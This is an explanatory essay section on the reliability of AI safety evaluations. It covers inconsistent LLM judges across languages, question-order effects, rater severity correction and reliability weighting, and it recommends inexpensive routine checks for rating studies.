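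In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge replies written by GPT-4o-mini on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and warnings. Some replies answered requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and others answered requests about violence, crime or self-harm. The researchers translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts changed. The table shows agreement on the safety question alone, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

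| Comparison | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence, crime and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with itself, across six languages | 100% (alpha undefined) | 84.6% (0.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself, across six languages | 80.0% (0.58) | 93.8% (0.76) |
| All six judges with each other, in English | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |

GPT-4o-mini's perfect score offers little reassurance, because the judge gave every reply the same verdict, evidently "safe". This leaves alpha undefined, and a program that always printed "safe" would have scored just as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the English replies unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. A developer who replaced one judge with the other would greatly change the published safety score without changing the model.

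Some of the changes between languages may be legitimate, because translation can alter a reply's meaning. Others look like errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one reply safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked. All six judges were small or older models by 2026 standards, so the strongest current models might do better.

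The order of questions can affect an automated judge's answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one fell by 46%. A developer who always used the original order would get repeatable results but would not detect this effect.

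Using several automated judges reveals some of these differences, but the judges' disagreements may be a poor guide to which items need human raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 open models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings and measured how far the ratings departed from its predictions. Large departures marked summaries that the group had difficulty judging consistently. When they compared only the larger models with three human experts, the two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their estimates of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09.

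Part of that gap may be noise, since three experts give only a rough idea of how hard a summary is to judge. The study also didn't cover safety. Still, a developer who sends people only the replies on which automated judges disagree should also send them a random sample of the rest. Otherwise, nobody would review replies that the automated judges agree on but people would rate differently.

### Does correcting raters erase legitimate views?

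A rater may have good reasons to be strict. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries wanted chatbots to say explicitly that they are not professionals. Correcting for severity would remove most of that objection from the final scores. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their own method could also obscure genuine minority perspectives.

The objection is weak when the purpose is to compare models. If the strict rater happened to judge more of one model's replies, the correction removes the effect of that chance assignment, and both models are still judged by the same standards. The objection is stronger when a developer publishes an absolute level of safety. In the example of the two raters, 18% is the unsafe rate for someone halfway between them, and choosing that person's standard is a decision about values. The developer could make that decision visible by publishing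 the 10% to 30% range alongside the 18%.

Weighting raters by estimated reliability gives unusual views even less influence. In one of STABLEVAL's real datasets, eight people rated conversations for abuse. The method estimated one person's accuracy at 0.52 and the others' at 0.65 to 0.80. But it had no independent record of which conversations were abusive, so it inferred this from the ratings. The low estimate could mean that the person was careless or had a different idea of abuse. Either way, the method gives that person's ratings less influence.

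Removing raters entirely is the hardest practice to defend when disagreement is the only evidence against them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging people in the lowest and highest 2.5% on measures such as severity. With 200 raters, this rule flags about ten people on each measure even if everyone does excellent work. The rule is a sensible way to choose whose ratings to review and whom to retrain, but a flag alone is a poor reason to delete a rater's answers.

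Evidence from a rater's own behavior, such as answering faster than anyone could read or repeatedly contradicting themselves on clear cases, is a better reason to remove them than disagreement with other raters. Even then, the developer should check that the remaining panel hasn't become stricter or more lenient. If a rater is consistent but unusual, the developer can ask for their reasons, perhaps using rules inferred by Annotator Policy Models, and keep the original ratings alongside any corrected scores.

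### Checks that could become routine

Some checks cost almost nothing if a developer plans them before collecting ratings. If 20 people each rate 500 replies at 50 cents per rating, the 10,000 ratings cost $5,000.

| Check | Problem it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store the rater, model and date with each rating | Uneven assignment that nobody can trace later | Almost none |
| Mix the models' replies and assign them at random | One model getting stricter raters | Almost none |
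| Include the same 50 replies in everyone's 500 | Unknown severity and missing overlap | No extra ratings, but 950 fewer different replies |
| Repeat 25 of those replies for each rater weeks later | Mistaking wavering for lasting disagreement | 500 ratings, or $250 |
| Reorder an automated judge's questions on a sample | Verdicts that depend on the order | A small amount of computing |

The 50 shared replies would give only a rough estimate of each person's severity. If one rater flags 30% of them and another flags 10%, the margin of error on the 20-point gap could be as large as 15 points. Fifty replies are enough to detect a serious imbalance, but correcting for it precisely would require more. Developers should choose the 50 at random, because a set of disputed replies would exaggerate how much the raters differ.

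Interviews, large panels for disputed replies and a full Rasch analysis with separate terms for each kind of question cost much more than the routine checks. Developers could save them for when those checks reveal a problem, or when a small change in the score would decide whether they release a model.
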